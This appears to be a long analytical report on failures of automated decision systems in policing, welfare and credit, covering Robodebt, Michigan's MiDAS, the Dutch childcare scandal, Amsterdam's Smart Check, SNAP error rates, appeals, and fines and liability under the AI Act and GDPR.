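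Software that predicts where crime will happen has been very inaccurate in at least one case. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Each was for a type of crime in a small area during a particular shift. Fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime. Patrols might have prevented some of the predicted crimes, but the local police said they had hardly used the software.

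Such software can be useful even with a low hit rate, since any one block is usually quiet on any one shift. Its predictions should be compared with the places officers would have chosen. In a randomised trial published in 2015, George Mohler and colleagues found that an algorithm of this kind predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as police analysts did, and that patrols following it reduced crime by an average of 7.4%. Several of the researchers had a stake in PredPol. The trial also counted only recorded crimes, which partly reflect where police patrol. A force that retrains its software on such records may therefore keep sending officers back to the same streets.

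## Benefits: error rates, fraud flags and the removal of human checks

Benefit agencies can often check a suspicion more easily than lenders or police forces. Most entitlements follow fixed rules, and a payslip or a call to an employer will usually show whether a claimant has broken them. The worst failures came when agencies stopped making these checks, or gave their staff no power to act on what they found.

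### Robodebt: a year's wages divided by 26

People on Australian welfare benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight, because each fortnight's payment depended on what they earned in it. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared those reports with tax office records to find overpayments, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. According to Information Age, the software divided a person's annual income by 26, treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight, and automatically raised a debt if that figure didn't match their reports.

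Suppose a casual fruit packer works for half the year, earning $2,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefits during that time. She has no work in the other half and correctly claims a benefit of $600 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, her benefit would fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above $100.

Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Someone who earned $1,000 in a fortnight would be due only $150, so the software treats $450 of each payment as an overpayment. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a bill of $5,850, although she owes nothing.

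Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady wages. Peter Whiteford, who studied the method for a royal commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that many benefit recipients don't have steady wages, and that averaging suits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year don't line up. Averaging could also hide real debts. If the packer had claimed all year, earning $1,300 in six fortnights and nothing in the other 20, she would be due $12,000. Averaging would put that figure at $13,000, so the software would miss an overpayment of $1,000.

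Before Robodebt, officers investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year and could ask employers for pay records. By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week. It left recipients to find the payslips, sometimes from years earlier, and used the average if they couldn't.

The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people before November 2019, Mortgage Business reports. The government wrongly recovered over $750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020, according to The New Daily (2023). In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the commission's finding that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals had rejected income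 averaging in numerous earlier cases, but the scheme continued.

Proper checks would have been cheap by comparison. Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. If an officer had spent two hours on each, at $60 an hour, the checks would have cost about $63 million. But they would also have shown that many of the debts didn't exist. The minister had proposed the scheme as a budget measure, and its promised savings depended partly on officers not checking the debts.

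### Michigan: fraud by default

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a $47 million automated system, MiDAS, to issue findings of fraud. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that the system ran without active human oversight, and that a fault in importing data meant it often made these findings without all the necessary information.

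When records conflicted, the system sent the claimant an online questionnaire with a ten-day deadline. Many of these people had stopped claiming and no longer checked their online accounts. If they didn't reply, the system recorded fraud and added a penalty of up to four times the disputed amount. It also spread wages evenly over a calendar quarter, much as Robodebt spread them over a year.

Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and an unanswered questionnaire is very weak evidence of that. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) argue that software is often ill-suited to judging intent. They wrote their report, *Rethinking the Loop*, for two American advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub.

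The state first reviewed 22,427 of the findings and decided that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). That figure is often given as the system's error rate, but it applies only to the first batch. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) put reversals at 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, from a further 28,000. By August the state could separate the findings that software had made alone:

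| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some involvement by staff | 22,589 | 44% |

Staff seem to have prevented many false accusations, although they may have handled different kinds of cases. Nearly half of their findings were still wrong, so restoring human review would not have been enough without better data and a rule against treating silence as proof of guilt. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban put the state's liability from the resulting lawsuits at $75 million.

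### The Netherlands: one possible answer

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model from 2013 to score applications for risk. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications but were not told what had raised the scores. According to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), the model flagged non-Dutch nationals more often and adapted to its own results, which reinforced the pattern. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

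Once an official opened a flagged file, a small gap in the paperwork could be ruinous. Suppose a family had childcare costs of €12,000, received €10,000 of that from the state, and could not prove it had paid €200 of its own share. If the benefit were reduced in proportion, the family would repay about €167. The tax authority instead demanded the full €10,000, because it read the law as all-or-nothing. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019.

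An official could therefore correctly find that €200 was missing and still ruin the family. An accuracy test would not have helped, because an auditor applying the same reading of the law would have marked the decision correct. Hiding the score from officials did not protect families either. DWP hides its model's rating so that officials judge each case on its merits, but that works only if the merits can change the outcome.

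Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned the next month.

### Arkansas: nurses without discretion

Arkansas's Medicaid programme pays for carers to help disabled people at home. For years, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help they needed. From January 2016 the nurse still visited and filled in a long questionnaire, but an algorithm used about 60 of the answers to place the person in a group with a fixed number of hours. The nurse could not change the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help getting out of bed, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

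The state reasonably complained that under the old method, two nurses could give different hours to people with the same needs. The algorithm was more consistent, but it systematically mishandled some conditions. Lawsuits revealed that the software ignored diabetes and that a coding error affected people with cerebral palsy, mostly by cutting their hours. A nurse in Dobbs's home could see that 32 hours were too few, but could not record this in a way that affected the result. In 2018 a state judge stopped the system because officials had not properly consulted the public before adopting it.

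De Liban was the legal aid lawyer who brought these cases, so *Rethinking the Loop* comes from an opponent of such systems, though one who has seen them closely. The report sensibly concludes from such errors that if software regularly underestimates the care that people with cerebral palsy need, an agency should have someone with more authority correct the software rather than rely on front-line staff to correct each file. Arkansas could correct neither the files nor the software until a court case exposed the fault. It could have kept most of the consistency by letting nurses add hours when they named a need the questionnaire had missed, and then checking which needs came up repeatedly.

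### An American rule from 1988

Much of the protection now proposed for AI already exists in US law on computer matching, an older technology. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 covers certain computerised comparisons of records involving federal agencies. Before an agency uses a match to cut, suspend or refuse a federal benefit, it normally has to verify the information independently, tell the person what it found, and give them time to contest it. They have 30 days unless the programme sets its own deadline.

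The Act is unusually precise about verification. Where relevant, the agency must confirm the amount of the income or asset, whether the person could actually use it, and when they had it. The last requirement would have ruled out Robodebt's method, since a yearly total can't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act lets an agency skip independent verification of some data on benefit payments if its data integrity board has a high degree of confidence that the data are accurate. The Act also generally doesn't cover a state that compares only its own records. Its verification requirement suits matches better than predictions, because an official can verify that a claimant earned £400 more than she declared, but nobody can verify a fraud score of 0.71. The nearest equivalent for scores would be a rule that a score may start an inquiry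 but never count as a reason for the decision.

### Measuring errors in food assistance

The other older safeguard is an accuracy standard for SNAP, the main US food benefit. It applies to payments no matter how the state decided them, so a state can't avoid it by switching between caseworkers and software.

Every month each state draws a random sample of households that receive SNAP, which adds up to about 1,000 or more a year in a large state. Reviewers interview the household, check its income and expenses, and work out what it should have received. Federal reviewers recheck some of these cases, and the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) adjusts the state's result for the disagreements. Errors below a small limit, $57 in fiscal 2025, don't count. The rate is then

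payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid

Suppose a state samples 1,020 households that received an average of $300 each, or $306,000 in total. If reviewers find $20,000 of overpayments and $4,480 of underpayments, the error rate is 8%, because underpayments are added to overpayments rather than subtracted from them.

The federal government has always paid for the benefits themselves. Under the 2025 budget law, states with error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost from October 2027. Brookings' *SNAP payment error rates by state, FY 2003–25* (2026) tracks the rates that will decide the bill, which rises in steps:

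| Error rate | State's share of benefits | Yearly cost if benefits total $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | None |
| 6% to under 8% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

For the first year, a state can choose its 2025 or 2026 rate. USDA (2026) announced in June that the national rate for 2025 was 10.62%, and Grocery Dive reports that all but 10 states were above 6%.

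A sample of this size is poorly suited to setting a charge that rises in sudden steps. If a fifth of households have an error, and the errors average 40% of a normal payment and vary by about as much, the measured rate will usually fall within 1.5 percentage points of the true one. A state whose true rate is exactly 8% would then have a roughly even chance of paying $100 million or $200 million. A sliding scale would use the same evidence more fairly. The law also postpones the charge for states with rates above about 13.3%, so for a year a state at 13% could pay heavily while one at 14% pays nothing.

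States also have an incentive to manipulate how error rates are measured. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their SNAP reviews on a consultant's advice. Federal rechecking makes such manipulation harder and becomes more important as the sums at stake grow.

### Why a refusal looks safer

The sample used to calculate the payment error rate includes only households that receive benefits. Reviewers check refusals and terminations separately, and the results don't affect a state's share of the cost.

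A caseworker might have an application for $300 a month and think there is an 85% chance that the family qualifies. Approving it adds an expected $45 a month to the state's payment errors (15% of $300). Refusing it adds nothing, even though a family that qualifies would lose $300 a month. By the threshold rule used earlier for fraud flags, refusal makes sense only if a wrongful payment is more than 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A state whose payment error rate is 0.1 percentage points above a $100 million step may act as if wrongful payments were that much worse.

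Other rules weaken the incentive to withhold benefits. States have deadlines for processing applications, refused families can appeal, and underpayments to existing recipients count as errors. But a state can easily justify asking for one more document, and a family that gives up never appears in the payment sample. Counting benefits lost through wrongful refusals in the same error rate would remove most of this incentive.

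Grocery Dive reports that USDA described the 2025 errors as over $10 billion of waste. "Waste" is a poor description, because the figure includes money the states should have paid and didn't, and USDA (2025) itself said the previous year's rate was "not a measure of program fraud". Feeding America (2026), which represents food banks, attributes the errors to unintentional mistakes by agencies with outdated technology and too few staff. Hiring more staff might therefore help, but the same law has made them more expensive for states. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) explains that states have had to pay 75% of SNAP's administrative costs since October 2026, up from 50%. A caseworker who costs $80,000 a year now costs the state $60,000 instead of $40,000.

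### Amsterdam tries to do it properly

Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate, despite following most of what experts recommend. When the city began designing it in 2019, caseworkers chose which applications to investigate, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Needless investigations burden applicants because investigators can demand bank records or visit people's homes.

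Amsterdam chose a type of model that lets staff see how each fact contributes to a score. The model used 15 facts, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an enforcement officer, who decided whether it deserved investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public register entry.

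The city also tested the model for bias before using it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an outside analysis that the city helped with, gives these results for the original version:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants: share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| All applicants: share wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate: share flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
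| Flagged applicants: share with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth a bias against Dutch ones. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second, so that needless investigations would fall equally on every group. But this measure understates the risk to honest people in a group where fewer applicants count as honest. It showed non-Dutch applicants as 29% worse off, while an honest non-Dutch applicant was 70% more likely to be flagged than an honest Dutch one.

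To correct the bias, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities whom officials had found worth investigating and less to those they hadn't, and did the reverse for applicants with non-Western nationalities. The gap on the chosen measure almost disappeared. In internal tests the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, who were found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

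The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, got the city to drop some variables, including age, but then called for the experiment to end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and the bias by nationality had reversed, now disadvantaging Dutch applicants.

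The extra flags probably arose because officials had judged more than half of the cases in the training data worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. If the true share of cases worth investigating is 50% in the training data and 7% among real applicants, and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1 in the training data. Adjusting for the lower base rate among applicants reduces those odds to about 0.096 to 1, a probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports considers this fault easy to fix with a higher threshold.

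The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the city had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, for example, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in six even if both groups faced the same risk. The pilot was perhaps too small to show whether the model was biased. Paul de Koning, who managed it, wanted another 12 months, but admitted that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

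Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. It had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte, and the hoped-for savings were €2.4 million a year. His decision was easy to defend because the model had failed at its main job as well as on fairness. But selection went back to caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured and not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision" in the article that the Pulitzer Center republished.

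Few agencies have done as much testing. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run the code meant to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups too often, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

### What DWP counts as a good result

Britain's DWP publishes tests of its Universal Credit Advances Model, but its standard for passing them is odd. The department measures how often the model refers people in a group and how often those referrals prove right. It calls the outcome "good" if both figures are higher than the comparison group's, or if both are lower.

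Couples passed the test, with the model referring them 0.83 times as often as single people and their referrals being right 0.24 times as often. Suppose the model refers 5% of single people and 40% of those referrals are right, so 3% of single people face a needless check. It would then refer 4.15% of couples, and fewer than one in ten of those referrals would be right, so about 3.75% of couples would face a needless check. Couples would be more likely than single people to face a needless check even though both ratios are below 1. This is true whenever more than about 21% of referrals of single people are right, but DWP doesn't publish that share.

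Age is also the only legally protected characteristic the tests cover, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the department's equality questions. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that internal documents show disparities in several pilot tools too.

### The agencies' case, and the price of checking

Agencies have good reasons not to return to checking everything by hand. DWP once required every Universal Credit claimant to attend a face-to-face appointment before it would pay an advance, which delayed honest people too. Losses from fraud can also be large. DWP's top official recalls about 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million, in the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (Schofield, 2025). Michigan, after wrongly accusing tens of thousands of people,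 made the opposite mistake in the pandemic and paid up to $8.5 billion on fraudulent claims, the Detroit Free Press reports.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban go too far when they call fraud by recipients rare without distinguishing between programmes. It may be rare among people on a long-standing benefit but common when criminals can apply online with stolen identities. The evidence that prediction is the best response to fraud is weaker, though. DWP's model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, while the department estimates that a programme in which staff review existing claims saved £581 million over a similar period. The reviews cost far more to run, so the two figures don't show which is better value, but they suggest that most of the savings come from ordinary checking.

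*Rethinking the Loop* begins by asking whether an agency should use an algorithm at all. If it does, the report recommends that:

- staff numbers rise with the number of automated decisions, so that reviewers have time to examine them
- reviewers see the raw information a claimant gave, as well as the system's interpretation of it
- managers investigate if staff suddenly override the system less often
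- dashboards reveal surges, such as a jump in notices about one issue
- staff can return to a fully human process if the system fails
- benefit recipients take part from the planning stage, with pay and a formal right to information.

Several of these measures would have helped in the cases above. Even a crude control limit on the number of letters would have drawn attention to Robodebt when the department began sending as many each week as it had previously sent in a year, although it wanted that increase. Recipients would have been the first to know that the Arkansas questionnaire missed something. In Amsterdam, however, recipients did take part and object, and the pilot went ahead anyway. The report also says that researchers have not established what training reviewers need or which form of review works best in benefits.

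Its boldest suggestion is that an agency should consider approving claims by default when it can't review the system's decisions in time. In the earlier example, 490 of the 670 flagged claims are honest. If each flagged claim is worth £500 a month, paying them all during a month's backlog gives £90,000 to fraudsters, while withholding them all keeps £245,000 from people entitled to it. The harm to an honest family that misses its rent is also harder to repair than the state's loss.

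The weakness is that organised criminals would learn to apply during a backlog, as they did in the pandemic. An agency could reduce that risk by confirming each claimant's identity first and limiting the default to a month's payment. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban accept that proper oversight will probably use up some of the savings agencies hope for. An agency that can't afford it should automate fewer decisions.

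## Appeals, penalties and liability: what makes the safeguards enforceable

Suppose the benefit agency stops the warehouse worker's payments because its software put another woman's wages in her file and an official approved the decision without checking. She needs the agency to tell her about the decision, explain it, have someone reconsider it and pay what it owes her. The agency should then look for other people whose files contain the same mistake. How hard the agency tries to prevent such errors will depend partly on how much they cost it.

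### From the notice to the repair

In the UK, she gets the four safeguards in Article 22C if the decision was solely automated. Under the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), the agency must explain her particular decision, including which factors contributed to it and whether another organisation's data influenced it. Repeating a general privacy notice isn't enough. She can see the mistake at once if the explanation names the employer who reported the wages, but probably not if it mentions only a "discrepancy in income".

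The agency must also tell her how to challenge the decision. The person who reconsiders it should see the original facts and any evidence she adds, and be able to change the result. The agency has one month to act on her request, or up to three if the case is complex. Article 22C doesn't require the agency to keep paying her in the meantime, so she could miss her rent even if she wins. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a minister can add safeguards or set deadlines by regulation, and could require a much faster review when someone loses their income. While the Act was still a bill, Public Law Project, a British legal charity, warned Parliament that the bill risked missing an opportunity to improve and clarify the safeguards.

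US constitutional law is stronger on timing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. But a hearing is of little use if nobody there can question the software. In Idaho, a formula set the Medicaid budgets of about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some of them challenged cuts, the state called the formula a trade secret, and hearing officers said they had no authority to question its results, according to the ACLU lawyers who sued. The lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, forced the state to disclose the formula. Because of errors and gaps, the state had discarded about two thirds of the records meant for building the formula. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure.

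*K.W. v. Armstrong* was a class action, so the ruling also helped people who had never appealed. An ordinary appeal may correct only one person's case. Australian tribunals, for example, rejected income averaging in many individual cases while the Robodebt scheme kept using it on everyone else. The ICO advises organisations to monitor the results of reviews, because regular reversals may indicate a problem with the system.

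### An explanation that matches the facts

The leading European case on explanations of automated decisions began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the rating, and the company replied that its method was a trade secret.

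In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes the case of a woman who was denied a contract because of the company's credit rating. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The city of Vienna was supposed to enforce the decision but refused, although the company had provided nothing more. Another court noticed that the information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the rating that had led to the denial.

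In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right. The court's summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. That would be much more helpful than the bare list of reasons that US lenders may give. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't simply exclude trade secrets from the right.

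The regulator's access matters because an individual can rarely tell whether an explanation is true. In the Austrian case, an expert wanted the company to disclose scores it had calculated with the same rule in the year around the complainant's, so that she could check her explanation against them. Few people could make that check, or would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for more than five years after winning in court.

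This right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act will also require deployers of most listed high-risk systems to explain, on request, the system's role in a significant adverse decision and the main elements of that decision. This duty will apply even if an official made the final choice.

### Why appeals measure errors badly

Agencies sometimes cite a low number of successful appeals as evidence that their decisions are accurate. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 1% of the people appeal, and 80% of them win. Even if the tribunal is always right, these figures are compatible with almost any error rate:

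| Refusals that were wrong | Wrongly refused people who appealed | Correctly refused people who appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (0.8%) | 100% | 0.2% |
| 500 (5%) | 16% | 0.2% |
| 4,000 (40%) | 2% | 0.3% |
| 9,980 (99.8%) | 0.8% | 100% |

The top and bottom rows are absurd, but the middle two are both believable. Many people with a good case don't appeal because they don't understand the notice, can't spare the time or don't know their file is wrong.

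Counts of successful appeals can also be misleading when used to compare groups. If 20% of wrongly refused people in one group appeal and only 5% in another, the same number of errors will produce four times as many successful appeals in the first group. The second group may appear to be treated better only because fewer of its members are able to appeal.

Penalising an agency for each appeal it loses could give it a reason to discourage appeals. If claimants had been winning 80 of 100 appeals, and clearer letters led to 200 appeals of which claimants won 150, the agency would be penalised for 70 more losses without having made any more mistakes. It could reduce its penalties by making the letters confusing again.

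A random check of refusals that nobody appealed solves most of this problem. Say the agency rechecks 400 of the other 9,900 refusals and finds 24 wrong, or 6%. That suggests about 594 errors among the 9,900. Adding the 80 that appeals corrected gives an overall error rate of 6.7%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 5% and 9.5%. At half an hour per file, the check takes 200 hours.

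### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green argues that laws should stop relying on human reviewers to catch errors early, even if appeals miss most errors. Of the 41 policies in his survey, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches fail. An agency can escape the restrictions by adding a nominal reviewer, officials often use their discretion in ways that make decisions worse, and none of the seven policies defined "meaningful" input precisely.

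British regulators have since offered a fuller definition, so the last objection is weaker than it was in 2022. But a reviewer can meet every criterion on paper and still miss errors, as many of the experiments on reviewers show. Green points out that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes.

Green's other main claim is that ineffective review makes bad systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a defendant's risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can only improve sentences by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use it if it mustn't change any. He argues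 that the court should have examined its doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness instead of relying on judges to compensate.

Green would make agencies justify a system before they use it, in two stages. In the first, an agency writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. He would ban some uses outright, including police face recognition. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

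| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps | People decide alone |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or entirely automated | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must test how they perform together. Green suggests starting with cheap experiments on members of the public, repeating them with the officials who will do the job, and monitoring overrides once the system is in use. Under Green's proposal, the public or an elected body must review the agency's report and approve the algorithm before the agency can use it.

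Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has something like the second stage. Since 2018, city departments have had to publish a report on a surveillance technology's uses and impacts, discuss it at an open meeting, and get the City Council's approval before using the technology.

### Can better review answer him?

Human review can work. Allegheny County's hotline staff limited the damage from faulty scores, and reviewing only the cases a system is uncertain about can reduce errors even when reviewing every case would increase them. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight but doubts that it can remove the problem. He also argues that even perfect reviewers would not justify using a system for an unjust purpose, and might make that use harder to oppose. This is a good argument about mass surveillance, but it hardly applies to checking a claimant's wages, which most people accept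 as legitimate.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, defend human oversight on grounds beyond accuracy. A person, unlike software, can answer for a decision. A person can also respond to circumstances, like a teacher who extends a deadline after learning that a failing student is caring for siblings. They conclude that the AI Act only partly serves these aims because it lacks provisions on organisation-wide oversight and on how long oversight should last.

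These values matter, but they depend on much the same conditions as accuracy. The Arkansas nurses' sympathy was useless because they couldn't add hours, and a clerk with two minutes per file can't fairly be held responsible for the result. Dignity also seems to require a hearing, which a claimant doesn't get when someone signs off on the decision without her knowledge.

Green is right to put the burden of proof on the agency. His plan is weaker when the agency fails to meet it, because the decisions are then left to unaided officials, who can also be biased, as in Amsterdam, and may do worse than the system he would keep out. A fair test would hold the existing process to the same standard. Public approval also protects benefit claimants less than people with more votes and influence, and the plan doesn't cover private lenders or landlords.

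### Who gets the blame

After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the police chief said on television that face recognition hadn't failed and blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green notes that the three companies behind the system also blamed its operators. The officers did investigate badly, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them a tool with known weaknesses.

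Data protection law mostly holds the organisation that uses the system responsible. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reports the regulator's warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when their AI acts autonomously. This makes sense because the organisation using the system usually sets the threshold, the caseload and the time allowed for each file.

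Vendors are harder to hold liable because the person harmed has no contract with them and they can argue that they only advise, as the tenant screening company did in the Connecticut case. The SCHUFA ruling partly addresses this problem in the EU by treating some scores as decisions. Elsewhere, the deployer may have to pay first and then try to recover the money from the vendor.

### When a fine is large enough

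Under Article 99 of the AI Act, a provider or deployer that breaches its duties for high-risk AI systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned uses, the maximum is €35 million or 7%. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. Each country decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a benefit agency might face no fine.

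Suppose a lender with a turnover of €2 billion saves €5 million a year by hiring too few reviewers, and faces a maximum fine of €60 million. Financially, the maximum fine deters the lender only if the chance of being fined in a given year is above 5 ÷ 60, or about 8%. If regulators usually impose a tenth of the maximum, the chance has to exceed 83%.

The high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so the best evidence on fines comes from the GDPR. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for making unlawful automated decisions and telling drivers too little about profiling (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and that the investigation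 followed complaints from 171 French drivers. The fine was the second largest ever under European privacy law, according to Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026).

A fine of 825 million euros should get the attention of any lender that has no human reviewers. But the fine concerned practices from 2018 to 2022, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that Uber has appealed and that three earlier Dutch fines also remain unresolved. Rijo describes the driver deactivations as having no human review. A regulator would find it harder to prove that a company's reviewers did nothing useful.

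Fines also depend on the regulator investigating. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics threatened the ICO with legal action in June, accusing it of "ignoring" thousands of complaints. If the critics are right, a British company's chance of paying a fine may be well below 8%.

### Lawsuits and contracts

A fine doesn't compensate the person harmed. The GDPR gives people a separate right to claim compensation, but the AI Act creates no liability regime. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive in 2025 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that make it easier to get evidence and prove a defect in complex technology. Those rules cover harms such as injury and property damage, but a lost benefit payment or discrimination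 is not enough by itself to support a claim.

A lawyer may cost a single claimant more than the missing payments, so American claimants have sometimes done better by suing together. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people whom the state's unemployment system had accused of fraud could seek damages from the state for due process violations.

A public agency has the most influence over a vendor before it signs the contract. It can demand test results at the threshold the agency will use, access to logs, notice of updates and the right to audit. It can also require the vendor to pay if audited errors exceed a limit or the promised reviewers turn out to be incapable. Bauer's formal model covers how large a contractual penalty the courts would enforce, but not regulators' fines.

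The model works like this, with invented sums for illustration:

1. An agency buys AI-assisted work worth €100,000 from a provider that promises capable human reviewers. The agency can't see whether they are capable, so the provider offers to pay if the work fails.
2. The agency can't always prove a failure. If it could normally do so 85% of the time, but the AI that checks the work shares many errors with the AI that produced it, the chance might fall to 51%. The promised payment then has to be about €196,000 to cover an average loss of €100,000.
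3. The payment can't exceed what the provider or its insurer can afford, or what a court will enforce.
4. English courts refuse to enforce a penalty that is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that a court would enforce four times the loss if it accepted that keeping capable reviewers is such an interest, and otherwise only the loss itself.
5. He also assumes that a court accepts the interest only if promises of this kind would actually work in the market. Whether they work depends on what people expect courts to enforce, so the reasoning runs in a loop.

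For England, the loop is

next expected multiple = 1 + 3 × share of cases in which the promise works at the current multiple

If people expect courts to enforce a promise to pay twice the loss, the promise works in about 46% of cases, and the expected multiple rises to 2.38 and eventually to four. If they expect 1.5 times the loss, it works in only about 1% of cases, and the multiple falls to 1.03 and then to one. The threshold between these outcomes is about 1.77. If insurers withdraw cover and providers can't afford to promise that much for long enough, the expected multiple falls to one and stays there even after cover returns.

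Bauer checked the loop's central logic with the proof checker Lean, so the doubts concern the assumptions. He acknowledges that no court has decided whether keeping capable reviewers is a legitimate interest. A court might accept that interest simply because Article 14 requires effective oversight, whether or not the market rewards such oversight, and the loop would then disappear. The figure of four comes from a case about default interest on a loan. Other plausible mixes of cases move the tipping point to between about 1.6 and 2.2. Bauer discloses that he runs a compliance firm.

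The English rule on penalties doesn't cover price adjustments, so the parties can avoid much of the problem by writing the payment as one. An agency could agree to pay €100,000 for work that meets an audited standard and €60,000 for work that doesn't. This seems more dependable than a large penalty clause, but it protects the agency's budget, and the warehouse worker benefits only if it leads the vendor to make fewer mistakes.

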